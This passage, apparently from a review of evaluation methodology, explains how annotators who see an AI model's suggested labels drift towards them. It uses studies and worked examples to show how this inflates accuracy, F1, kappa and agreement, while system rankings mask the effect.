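Even the most experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so the gaps combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the ten correct suggestions at the start served to establish the system's credibility. They may have strengthened the effect, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment can't show by how much.

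A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers assessed brain scans for aneurysms, and on some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without it. Experience can evidently give full protection on some tasks, though the study had too few readers to establish how often.

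Eye movements provide more direct evidence of reduced effort. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also looked at those cases less often and for a shorter time. Anchoring alone does not easily explain this reduced viewing, since a reader who only adjusted too little from a starting value could still have searched the whole image.

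For numerical judgements, researchers can measure how far people move towards a suggestion using the weight of advice, which is (final answer − first answer) ÷ (suggestion − first answer). If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and that moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of their own view. A shift towards the suggestion is therefore not a mistake in itself, but even a sensible shift makes the final label depend on the model.

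In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make such estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Performance improved overall. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first one. They put the rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at about 7%. The experts did no second round without the AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The experts and the AI were also looking at the same cells, so their estimates would have been related even if the experts had never seen the AI's.

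### Judging before or after the machine

If a suggestion influences people because they see it first, asking them to commit to an answer beforehand should help. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with 150 people from Spain, who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. Participants rated the defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high, and also confirmed or changed an AI's verdict. Half gave their own rating before seeing the AI's verdict, and half gave it afterwards. The AI was fictional, and its verdict contradicted the witness statements only in the last case.

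In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's verdict. But when the people who had judged first then saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% ended with the right answer. That was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2% at the same step.

Only 25 of the 150 people agreed with the machine's wrong verdict, while 58 gave the right one. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. Someone who wanted to save effort would have pressed the button to confirm the machine's verdict. Anchoring predicts this kind of compromise, although someone who treated the AI's verdict as one more piece of evidence might also choose "medium". Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, cites this experiment as evidence that people usually agree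 blindly with a machine that gives its answer first, but far more people compromised than agreed. Many labelling tasks offer no middle option, so an annotator with the same doubts would have to accept or reject the model's label.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, had similar results. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had seen a wrong verdict from the AI rated the defendant's guilt about ten points closer to that verdict than people who hadn't. When participants confirmed or changed the AI's verdicts, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three cases the AI had misjudged right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

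For labelling, this means that annotators who judge before seeing the model's output give an independent first answer, but perhaps not an independent revision. A project that stores the first answer therefore has an independent label. If it keeps only the revision, it may lose most of the benefit of having annotators judge first.

### Conditions that strengthen the effect

Suggestions seem to matter most when the item is ambiguous. In the first of the two courtroom experiments, some witness statements were ambiguous, and seeing the AI's correct verdicts first raised the share of people who got both of those cases right from 35.1% to 63.2%. In the second, where the statements were clear, correct verdicts made no significant difference. The experiments also used different answer scales, so the comparison is loose. Ambiguity may also explain why suggestions influenced Schroeder's crowd workers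 much more than they influenced Chow's pathologists.

Plausible errors are harder to catch than obvious ones. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the reporting rules to recognise. Some workers would probably have misread those tables without a suggestion. Even so, an annotator who doesn't know the rule has no reason to overrule the model. As models improve, fewer of their errors are likely to be as obvious as the one on the tweet about Naomi Campbell, so annotators could catch a smaller share of errors even if they remain just as careful.

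In the pathology experiment, experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. They did not abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Fatigue might have the same effect in jobs with thousands of items, but there is little evidence for this. Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave each person only ten tables, and they suspect that typing in corrections would feel more of a burden later in a long task.

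Pre-filled answers should strengthen the effect because correcting one always takes more work than leaving it alone. The emissions experiment supports this indirectly, since people corrected less when corrections took more effort. A direct test would show some annotators a suggestion as text and others the same suggestion already entered in the form. Schroeder and colleagues came close by highlighting options, but people still had to tick each box themselves.

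## How accepted suggestions raise the score

Whenever an annotator replaces their own answer with the model's, one disagreement disappears and the model appears to have made one fewer error. How much this raises the score depends heavily on the measure. Changing the same 15 labels in a set of 200 can add less than eight points to accuracy and more than thirty to F1.

### From disagreements to accuracy

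Let A be the model's accuracy against independent labels, so that people and the model disagree on a share 1 − A of the items. Once people see the suggestions, they settle some of those disagreements the model's way. They may also reject a few suggestions that they would have matched unaided, which creates new disagreements. If c is the net share of disagreements that disappears, measured accuracy becomes

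A + c(1 − A)

If the model starts at 80% accuracy and people settle half of the disagreements in its favour, it scores 90%. More generally, if it starts at accuracy A and people settle a fraction c of the disagreements in its favour, its apparent error rate falls from 1 − A to (1 − c)(1 − A), so c is the relative reduction in apparent error.

A small rise in accuracy can correspond to a large c. One of the taggers that Berzak and colleagues tested rose from 95.3% to 97.6% accuracy when the reference came from people correcting its own output, which cut its apparent errors by about half.

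The formula doesn't depend on who was right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, while unaided people make 100 mistakes that are independent of the model's. On average, both will be wrong on 10 items. That leaves 90 disagreements in which the model is right and 90 in which people are, so measured accuracy is 82%. If people then see the model's suggestions and switch in exactly the 90 cases where the model is right, measured accuracy rises to 91%, and the share of correct labels rises from 90% to 99%. Switching in exactly the 90 cases where the model is wrong also raises measured accuracy to 91%, but it lowers the share of correct labels to 81%. Real annotators will fall somewhere between these extremes, and we can't tell where from the score.

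### F1 and the rare label

F1 usually changes more. In an invented example with 200 quotes, unaided people give a label to 20 quotes and the model gives it to 30, with 12 in common. The model therefore labels 18 quotes that people did not and misses 8 that they did. Its precision is 0.40, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.48.

Reviewers then see the model's labels. They accept 11 of the 18 extra ones and leave out 4 of the 8 that the model missed, perhaps because nothing on the screen reminded them to look. The left half of the next table shows the result. The right half shows the effect of the same 15 changes on a common label that starts with the same number of disagreements between people and the model.

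| | Rare label, independent | Rare label, assisted | Common label, independent | Common label, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the label | 12 | 23 | 92 | 103 |
| Only the model | 18 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Only people | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Neither | 162 | 166 | 82 | 86 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 94.5% | 87% | 94.5% |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

In both cases, disagreements fall from 26 to 11, a 58% reduction in errors, and accuracy rises by 7.5 points. F1 rises by 0.33 for the rare label but by only 0.07 for the common one.

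The difference comes from the quotes that neither people nor the model marked, which accuracy counts and F1 ignores. For the rare label, these quotes make up 162 of the 174 original agreements. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that overall agreement is a weighted average of agreement on positive answers, which is the same as F1, and agreement on negative answers. The weights are the shares of positive and negative answers across both labellers, here 0.125 and 0.875, so the poor agreement on positives has little effect on the 87%.

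Rarity matters only because it tends to raise the number of disagreements relative to the number of shared labels. If TP, FP and FN stand for true positives, false positives and false negatives, F1 can be written as

2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

so it depends entirely on how many disagreements there are for each true positive. With a rare label, a handful of doubtful quotes can easily outnumber the clear ones. A rare label whose few cases are all obvious would leave suggestions little to change.

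The formula also shows that accepting an extra suggestion raises F1 more than leaving out a label that the model missed. Accepting the suggestion turns a false positive into a true positive, which adds two to the top of the fraction and one to the bottom. Leaving out the label turns a false negative into a true negative, which only takes one off the bottom. In the invented example, the 11 acceptances alone would raise F1 from 0.48 to 0.75, and the 4 omissions alone would raise it to 0.52.

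Accepted suggestions also raise recall, because they lengthen the list of correct labels without adding to the model's misses, so the misses become a smaller share of the list. Even if the reviewers had kept all eight labels that the model missed, recall would still have risen from 0.60 (12 out of 20) to 0.74 (23 out of 31).

The New York vaccine quotes show the same pattern. In the results Schroeder and colleagues report, GPT-4's F1 scores rose by an average of 0.38 on labels that the unassisted crowd gave to ten or fewer of the 200 quotes, and by 0.27 on more common labels. Llama's scores rose by 0.43 and 0.29. The rare labels started from lower scores, and in both groups the suggestions closed roughly 60% of the gap between GPT-4's original F1 and a perfect one, so the larger gains don't show that people were more suggestible about rare labels. The comparison is also rough, because there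 are only eight labels in one group and twelve in the other, and a label that the crowd happened to underuse would look both rare and badly predicted.

### Why correcting for chance doesn't help

A researcher worried about chance agreement will probably report kappa, but in the example kappa also rises, from 0.41 to 0.78, almost as steeply as F1.

Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reading kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, as one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. For the rare label, observed disagreement falls from 13% to 5.5%. Chance disagreement rises only from 22% to about 24%, because it depends only on how often each side uses the label. Kappa therefore corrects for random agreement but not for agreement that comes from copying a suggestion.

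Kappa is also not much of a cross-check on F1 when a label is very rare. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* deals with medical images, where the places in which neither reader found anything are too many to count. As the number of these places grows, kappa approaches twice the shared findings divided by the total findings of both readers, which is the formula for F1. If we add 1,800 quotes that nobody marked to the invented example, F1 stays at 0.48 and 0.81, and kappa becomes 0.47 and 0.80. The suggestions raise accuracy only from 98.7% to 99.5%, so a reader who saw only accuracy might conclude that they made almost no difference.

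### What majority voting does to a shared pull

Majority voting works well when people slip on different items. A suggestion, however, is the same for everyone who sees it.

Suppose that each of five annotators accepts a given suggestion with probability p, and that they decide separately. The probability that at least three accept it is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that each annotator accepts | Chance that the majority accepts |
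|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |

If each annotator has less than a 50% chance of accepting a suggestion, majority voting protects the labels by making the suggestion even less likely to be adopted. Above 50%, voting makes adoption more likely, and adding annotators strengthens the effect. For example, if each annotator has a 60% chance of accepting, a panel of five adopts the suggestion 68% of the time, and a panel of fifteen adopts it 79% of the time.

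Majority voting can also magnify a change in individual behaviour. Suppose an annotator would give a doubtful label 30% of the time unaided and 60% of the time after seeing it suggested. The individual's chance of giving the label rises by 30 percentage points, while the majority's rises by 52, from 16% to 68%. Voting can also magnify the effect of the model leaving a label off its list. If the omission lowers an annotator's chance of giving the label from 60% to 40%, the majority's chance drops from 68% to 32%.

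Annotators are more likely to accept some suggestions than others. If each assisted New York annotator had a 70% chance of accepting any given GPT-4 label, a majority would accept the labels about as often as was observed. But unanimous acceptance would occur for only 17% of the labels, well below the 28–38% that Schroeder and colleagues found. Most likely, nearly everyone accepted some of the suggestions, while opinion on others was divided. When annotators vote, suggestions that appeal to a clear majority almost always enter the reference labels, whether they are right or merely plausible, and those that most people doubt almost always drop out.

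### Unrelated errors lower a good model's score

Bad labels do not always flatter a model. If the mistakes in the reference have nothing to do with the model's own, they usually make a good model look worse. For a task with two possible answers, let A now stand for the model's true accuracy and e for the share of reference labels that are wrong. The model matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong, so measured accuracy is

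A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

With a true accuracy of 90% and 10% of the labels wrong, the result is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, as in the example with 1,000 questions.

The loss can be much larger for a rare condition. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a practice that is spreading in radiology. An LLM extracts diagnoses from the written reports on patients' scans, and researchers use those diagnoses to test a separate model that reads the images. The simulation had 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 had the disease. The LLM found all 1,000 but also labelled 10% of the healthy patients as ill, which added 900 false cases. An image model that made no mistakes would flag only 1,000 of the 1,900 patients labelled ill, so its measured sensitivity (the medical term for recall) would be 53%.

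(The study's abstract gives this result for an LLM that mislabels only 5% of healthy patients. That would make the figure 69%, and the results section agrees with the arithmetic above.)

When 90% of patients were ill, an LLM that missed 10% of the true cases lowered the perfect model's measured specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, to about 53%. Chavoshi and colleagues also simulated an image model with 95% sensitivity and specificity. When 10% of patients were ill and the LLM mislabelled more than 5% of the healthy ones, the model's measured sensitivity was below its true value in every simulated trial.

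The simulated trials treated the LLM's errors as independent of the image model's, as the study acknowledges, and a perfect model has no errors for the labels to share. The result therefore doesn't show that LLM-made labels generally understate performance. Independence is a reasonable assumption when one system reads reports and the other reads images, but it is much harder to defend when both are language models reading the same text. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025), generative models that classified YouTube replies agreed more with one another than with the manual labels. When one of them makes an error, another is therefore more likely than chance to make the same one.

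### Errors that the model and the labels share

We can put unrelated and shared errors into one formula. Let q be the share of items on which the model and the reference are both wrong. For a task with two answers, measured accuracy is then

A − e + 2q

The next table applies this to a model with a true accuracy of 90% and a reference with 10% of its labels wrong.

| Share of the reference's errors that the model also makes | Measured accuracy |
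|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 10% (unrelated errors) | 82% |
| 50% | 90% |
| All | 100% |

The model scores above its true accuracy only if it shares more than half of the reference's errors. A good model seldom shares close to half if its errors are unrelated to the reference's. Accepted suggestions can quickly raise the share above half, because each wrong suggestion an annotator accepts adds the model's error to the reference.

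Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, worked through both situations for the same classifier. There were 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and the classifier was right on 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives. Foody scored it against a perfect reference and then against two references with 10% of their labels wrong. In one, the errors were unrelated to the classifier's. In the other, they all fell on cases that the classifier had also got wrong. The counts give these scores:

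| | Perfect reference | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The two flawed references are equally accurate, but the classifier's F1 is nearly twice as high against one as against the other. The earlier accuracy formula also applies to the case of shared errors. The classifier made 200 errors and the reference adopted 100 of them, so the measured accuracy is 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90.

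Foody repeated the exercise with a classifier no better than a coin toss and reference labels that were wrong on 30% of cases because they shared some of the classifier's errors. The score this time was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which some researchers recommend as a safer alternative to F1. The coefficient should be zero for a coin toss and one for a perfect classifier, but it came out as high as 0.65.

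For recall, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive an expression that separates the loss from reference errors in general from the gain when the errors go together:

measured recall = true recall − (1 − π)(1 − s)J ÷ r + [π × cov₁ + (1 − π) × cov₀] ÷ r

Here π is the share of items that truly have the label, s is the reference's specificity, J is the model's recall plus its specificity minus one, and r is the share of items that the reference marks as positive. cov₁ is the covariance between the model's answers and the reference's among items that truly have the label, and cov₀ is the same covariance among items that don't. Both are zero when the model's errors are unrelated to the reference's. In Foody's example, the loss of 0.30 lowers recall from 0.80 to 0.50, and with shared errors the gain of 0.44 then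 raises it to 0.94.

If every item the reference marks is truly positive, s equals one and there is no loss, so any positive covariance pushes measured recall above its true value. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference test gives no false alarms but misses half of the patients with typhoid. A new test that truly detects 80% of these patients has a measured sensitivity of 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with the disease.

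*Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) shows that correlated errors can either raise or lower a score. When the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 and their errors are moderately correlated, comparing them understates the test's sensitivity for a rare disease and overstates it for a common one. In terms of Subtil and colleagues' formula, the gain is sometimes smaller than the loss.

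That caution applies to comparisons with the truth. If the independent labels are noisy enough, an assisted score can be higher than the score against them and still be below the model's true performance. The comparison with independent labels is simpler for accuracy, which rises whenever annotators switch more labels to the model's answer than away from it, whether or not that answer is correct.

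To correct a score for errors in assisted labels, a researcher has to know which of the errors the model shares, as well as how many labels are wrong. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and that these errors are unrelated to the model's. A model with a true accuracy of 90% then has a measured accuracy of 82%, and subtracting 0.10 from 0.82 and dividing by 0.80 recovers the 90%. If the model instead shares half of the label errors, its measured accuracy is 90%, which happens to be correct, and the same correction raises it to 100%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several published correction methods on simulated data with correlated errors, and all of them performed poorly, as expected of methods designed for independent errors.

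### Incorporation bias in medical testing

Medical researchers knew about this problem long before anyone used an LLM to label text. They call its simplest form incorporation bias, which occurs when the result of the test under study is part of the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* illustrates it with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The reference standard is whether the patient had surgery, but the surgeons looked at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate, so the X-ray influenced the outcome it was supposed to predict.

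A related problem, diagnostic review bias, can arise when the person who interprets the reference test knows the result of the test under study. A positive result may make them search harder for signs of disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study that compared ultrasound with venography, an X-ray examination of the veins. The study did not report whether the people reading the venograms knew the ultrasound results.

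LLM-assisted labelling can involve either bias. An annotator who reads a suggestion and then fills in an empty form is in the same position as the venogram reader. In post-editing, the form already contains the model's label, so the test result is part of the reference, which is closer to incorporation bias. The scoring arithmetic is the same in both cases.

Medicine usually deals with this by blinding, or keeping the test result from whoever determines the reference. The equivalent in labelling is to use independent labels. These remove the model's influence on the annotators, but they don't guarantee that the annotators' errors are unrelated to the model's. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, and found none in which the model's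 output had entered the human labels. In 33 of the studies, however, the labels came from people reading the same image as the model. Many of these lesions don't appear on an ordinary dental X-ray, so a person and a model reading the same X-ray will both miss them, even though neither influenced the other.

Alkhattab and Bokhary cite one commercial platform with a sensitivity of 92.3% when measured against experts who had read the same images, but 47.9% against blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. The figures come from separate evaluations, so other differences may account for some of the gap. Text labelling has a similar weakness, because annotators and LLMs read the same words and an ironic remark may mislead both. So even if annotators never see the model's answers, its score can overstate how often it is right.

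## Why high agreement stops being evidence of good labels

Researchers who show annotators a model's suggestions often defend the resulting labels by reporting how often the annotators agree with each other and with the model. Agreement between annotators suggests that the task is clear and the annotators are competent. If they agree with the model just as often, the model seems to be about as good as a person.

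*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) makes a typical argument for label quality based on high agreement. An LLM annotated 626 traces, and three experts independently reviewed 25 of them. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the LLM 95.7% of the time. The paper concludes that the LLM's annotations were comparable in quality to the experts'. The figures support that conclusion only if the experts made their judgements without seeing the LLM's annotations or consulting each other.

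### How copying raises both figures

Suppose two annotators and a model answer the same yes-or-no questions, and any two of the three agree on 70% of them. The annotators then see the model's answers. Each copies the model on a random 60% of the questions and answers the rest as before.

Each annotator now agrees with the model on all the copied questions and on 70% of the others, which makes 88% overall. Both annotators copy on 36% of the questions (0.6 × 0.6), so there they are certain to agree. On the remaining 64%, at least one of them answers unaided, and they agree 70% of the time. Their agreement with each other is therefore 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.70, or 81%. If r is the original agreement and c is the share of answers that each person copies, the two figures become

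person with model: r + c(1 − r)

person with person: r + c²(1 − r)

Nobody has learned anything new about the questions. If all three started out equally accurate, with unrelated errors, each was right 82% of the time, because two such annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). Copying a random selection of answers from an equally accurate model leaves each annotator's accuracy at 82%. But a reader who assumed that the annotators had worked independently would draw very different conclusions:

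| | Without suggestions | With 60% copied |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 70% | 81% |
| Agreement with the model | 70% | 88% |
| Annotators' accuracy, as the reader would infer it | 82% | 89% |
| Model's accuracy, as the reader would infer it | 82% | 98% |
| True accuracy of each annotator and of the model | 82% | 82% |
| True accuracy of a majority vote among five annotators | 95% | 85% |

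The reader would take a model that is wrong on almost one question in five for a nearly perfect one. Majority voting also becomes much less useful, because people who copy the same model often share its mistakes, so the labels from the vote get worse while agreement improves. (Kappa between the annotators rises too, from 0.40 to 0.62 if yes and no are equally common.)

Real annotators don't copy suggestions at random, so their accuracy may rise or fall depending on which ones they accept. The two agreement figures and the model's score rise in both cases.

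In the example, people agree with the model more than with each other. Copying produces this pattern because anyone who copies the model is certain to match it, while two people are certain to match each other only if both copy. Researchers may take the pattern as a sign that the model is better than a typical annotator, which would be reasonable if the annotators had worked independently.

A similar puzzle arose in part-of-speech tagging before LLMs. Berzak and colleagues had pairs of people tag 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank's standard test section without any machine output. After a round of checking, the pairs agreed on 95.7% of words. Automatic taggers had been matching the treebank's own tags on more than 97% of words for over a decade. The taggers could have learned the treebank's conventions by training on other parts of it, which would be a legitimate advantage. But the treebank's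 tags also began as a program's output, so the comparison doesn't establish that taggers had become better than people.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises measured agreement between them. In their New York experiment, suggestions more than tripled the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose. They argue that researchers who cite such agreement as a sign of reliability need to be confident that the model's labels are more correct than people's, which is often what those researchers were trying to find out.

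Agreement can also rise because the labels have improved. In Berzak's experiment, two people tagged each sentence from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the versions. The review reduced disagreement from 5.2% of words to 4.4%, presumably because the reviewers caught slips. The gain was much smaller than in the original Penn experiment, where everyone corrected the same program's output, but it is easier to trust because the versions had no common source.

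### Checking citations at TREC 2024

In 2024, TREC collected labels from trained assessors, both with and without suggestions. Its track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) was for systems that search a collection of documents and write an answer with citations. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments of 45 submissions with those of NIST's assessors. For each sentence of an answer, GPT-4o and the assessor each judged whether the first passage it cited gave full, partial or no support.

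For 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch. For another 14, they also saw GPT-4o's label, which they could use as a reference.

| | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Assessor and GPT-4o gave the same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o chose "full support", assessor "no support" | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| All other disagreements | 38.1% | 21.6% |
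| Pairs the assessors labelled "no support" | 35% | 31% |
| Pairs GPT-4o labelled "no support" | 18% | 19% |

Exact matches rose by 16 percentage points, and Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published label counts, rose from about 0.33 to 0.57. The two conditions covered different topics, so the suggestions may not account for all of the increase. GPT-4o used its three labels in similar proportions in both sets, which makes it less likely that one set was much easier, but doesn't rule it out.

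The suggestions seem to have influenced the close calls most. Cases in which GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was no support were about as common in both conditions. The other disagreements, mostly between neighbouring levels, fell by more than 40%. Thakur and colleagues concluded that assessors who saw GPT-4o's label were more likely to agree with it unless it was an obvious mistake. This fits evidence from other tasks that people catch obvious errors more easily than plausible ones.

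Thakur and colleagues cite both match rates as promising for the use of LLMs as judges. The 56% rate is relevant evidence because the assessors hadn't seen GPT-4o's answers, but the 72% rate adds very little because it comes from assessors who had seen them.

### Who was right when they disagreed

Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled 537 of the disagreements, about 15 per topic. Another person then judged these pairs from scratch, and so did Llama 3.1 405B, a larger version of the Llama model in Schroeder's experiment.

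| Independent person compared with | Exact match, from scratch | Exact match, post-editing | Kappa, from scratch | Kappa, post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| NIST assessor | 31% | 37% | −0.03 | 0.07 |

The independent judge agreed with GPT-4o more often in both conditions. In post-editing, the assessors' labels matched the judge's on only 37% of the pairs where they had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it. This result is the more surprising one because we might expect people to have good reasons for overruling a suggestion.

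Thakur and colleagues looked at individual cases and found some clear errors by the assessors. Assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and had sometimes marked a sentence as supported when the passage didn't mention its claim, perhaps because they already knew the claim was true. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as confusing police with security specialists. The re-judging is good evidence that independent human labels contain errors and that some of a model's disagreements with them are not the model's fault.

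This result is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge, because there was only one independent judge and the three sources tended to choose different labels. On the sampled pairs, the NIST assessors chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half of the time, and the independent judge chose "full support" half of the time. A stricter independent judge might have agreed with the assessors. The kappa values are also hard to compare with ordinary ones, because GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed on every sampled pair, so anyone who matches GPT-4o contradicts the assessor.

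Llama's labels agreed with GPT-4o's more than the person's did (kappa of 0.60 versus 0.46). Llama also labelled about half of the pairs "partial support", so the higher agreement may reflect a tendency that the two models share.

The re-judging doesn't show whether the post-edited labels were good, because the sample left out every pair on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed. The post-editing condition had about 3,000 such pairs, including any pair where an assessor accepted a wrong suggestion. To estimate how often this happened, someone would have to judge a sample of those pairs without seeing GPT-4o's label.

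Berzak and colleagues did check accepted suggestions, and their result suggests the opposite. They produced three versions of the labels for the same 360 sentences. One started from a person's work, and the other two from the output of different parsers, which are programs that analyse grammar. A reviewer corrected each version. Where the versions differed, someone who had not worked on the sentence ranked the options without knowing their source. These judges preferred the version that started from a person's work in 57–64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label.

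The judges preferred the human-based label much more often, 74–85% of the time, where a reviewer had approved one parser's label that differed from both the other parser's label and the human-based one. Where both parsers had given the same label, the judges were close to evenly split. The comparison slightly favours the human-based version, because two people had worked on it and only one on each of the others. Even so, the reviewers had months of experience and had to mark their approval of every line, and they still let through many labels that a fresh judge would have rejected.

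### Why system rankings hide the effect

Many evaluations use labels to rank systems, so researchers often test labels by the rankings they produce. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues did this in a 2024 study of relevance labels for the same TREC track. They compared four procedures: automatic grading by GPT-4o, manual grading, unaided human grading of a pool that GPT-4o had filtered, and human editing of GPT-4o's grades for that pool.

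The study scored each system by nDCG@20, a measure of its top 20 results that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. It then used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking under GPT-4o's labels with the ranking under each set of human labels. There are two ways to do this. The per-topic figure ranks the systems separately on each topic and averages the resulting taus. The run-level figure averages each system's scores over all topics first, then compares the two overall rankings. (In TREC's vocabulary, a run is the set of results that a system submits.)

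| Human labels compared with GPT-4o's | Per-topic tau | Run-level tau |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| Filtered | 0.616 | 0.885 |
| Post-edited | 0.718 | 0.867 |

GPT-4o's labels and the manual labels ranked 22% of system pairs in opposite orders on a typical topic, ignoring ties. When post-edited labels replaced the manual ones, this fell to 14%. The filter explains part of the drop, because the passages it removes count as irrelevant in both sets of labels. The further rise in per-topic Kendall's τ, from 0.616 to 0.718, is what we would expect if the assessors moved towards the grades they saw. The run-level correlations, however, fall slightly.

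Averaging over topics hides the effect because differences between two sets of labels tend to cancel out. Suppose that, according to people's labels, one system beats another by 0.05 on every topic. Switching to GPT-4o's labels changes that gap by a random amount on each topic, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. On a single topic, the two sets of labels put the systems in the same order 69% of the time, which corresponds to a tau of 0.38. If post-editing halves the random changes, the order matches 84% of the time, and tau rises to 0.68.

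When the gap is averaged over 27 topics, the number in the manual arm, its random changes are only about a fifth as large as on a single topic. The two sets of labels then agree on the order more than 99% of the time, even without post-editing. Tau is already 0.99, so it has almost no room to rise when people start to follow the model.

Averaging also hides a consistent difference in strictness. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues found that assessors generally applied stricter criteria than GPT-4o, which more often drew inferences that people considered unwarranted. If a model is too generous to all systems by about the same amount, their order doesn't change. The run-level correlations in the citation study were likewise above 0.79, even though GPT-4o and the unaided assessors disagreed on 44% of the pairs.

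Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues concluded from the run-level results that automatic labels could replace manual ones for measuring systems' overall effectiveness, and that having people work with the model's output brought no obvious benefit. Even if they are right, run-level correlation is a poor test of whether the suggestions influenced the assessors. Someone who looked only at those figures would conclude that the suggestions had no influence.

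Run-level correlation can also be high because the systems are easy to tell apart. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the same data and found that the tau of 0.89 between automatic and manual labels fell to 0.51 among the best 20 of the 75 systems. The two sets of labels put about a quarter of the pairs in that group in opposite orders. The system ranked first under GPT-4o's labels was fifth under the assessors', and the assessors' top system was sixth under GPT-4o's.

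Some of this drop is unavoidable, since the best systems have similar scores and two groups of people would probably also disagree about their order. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that statistical noise may have caused some of the differences, as there were only 27 manual topics and the original study gave no error bars. For the same reason, the small fall in run-level tau under post-editing deserves little weight.

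A year later, the gap between agreement on individual labels and agreement on rankings was even wider. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report that the best set of automatic relevance labels matched the assessors' on only 34% of items, with a kappa of 0.21. The task was harder than in 2024, with longer questions and a five-point scale that depended on how many parts of the question a passage answered. Yet the system rankings based on automatic labels from a group of models were much the same as those based on the assessors' labels, with the same two systems first and second on nDCG@30. On citation support, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave almost every system a higher score than the assessors did, but the rankings were again similar.

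Agreement on how systems rank may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know which systems are better overall, but it doesn't show how well a model labels individual items, because a ranking can stay the same even when many labels are wrong.

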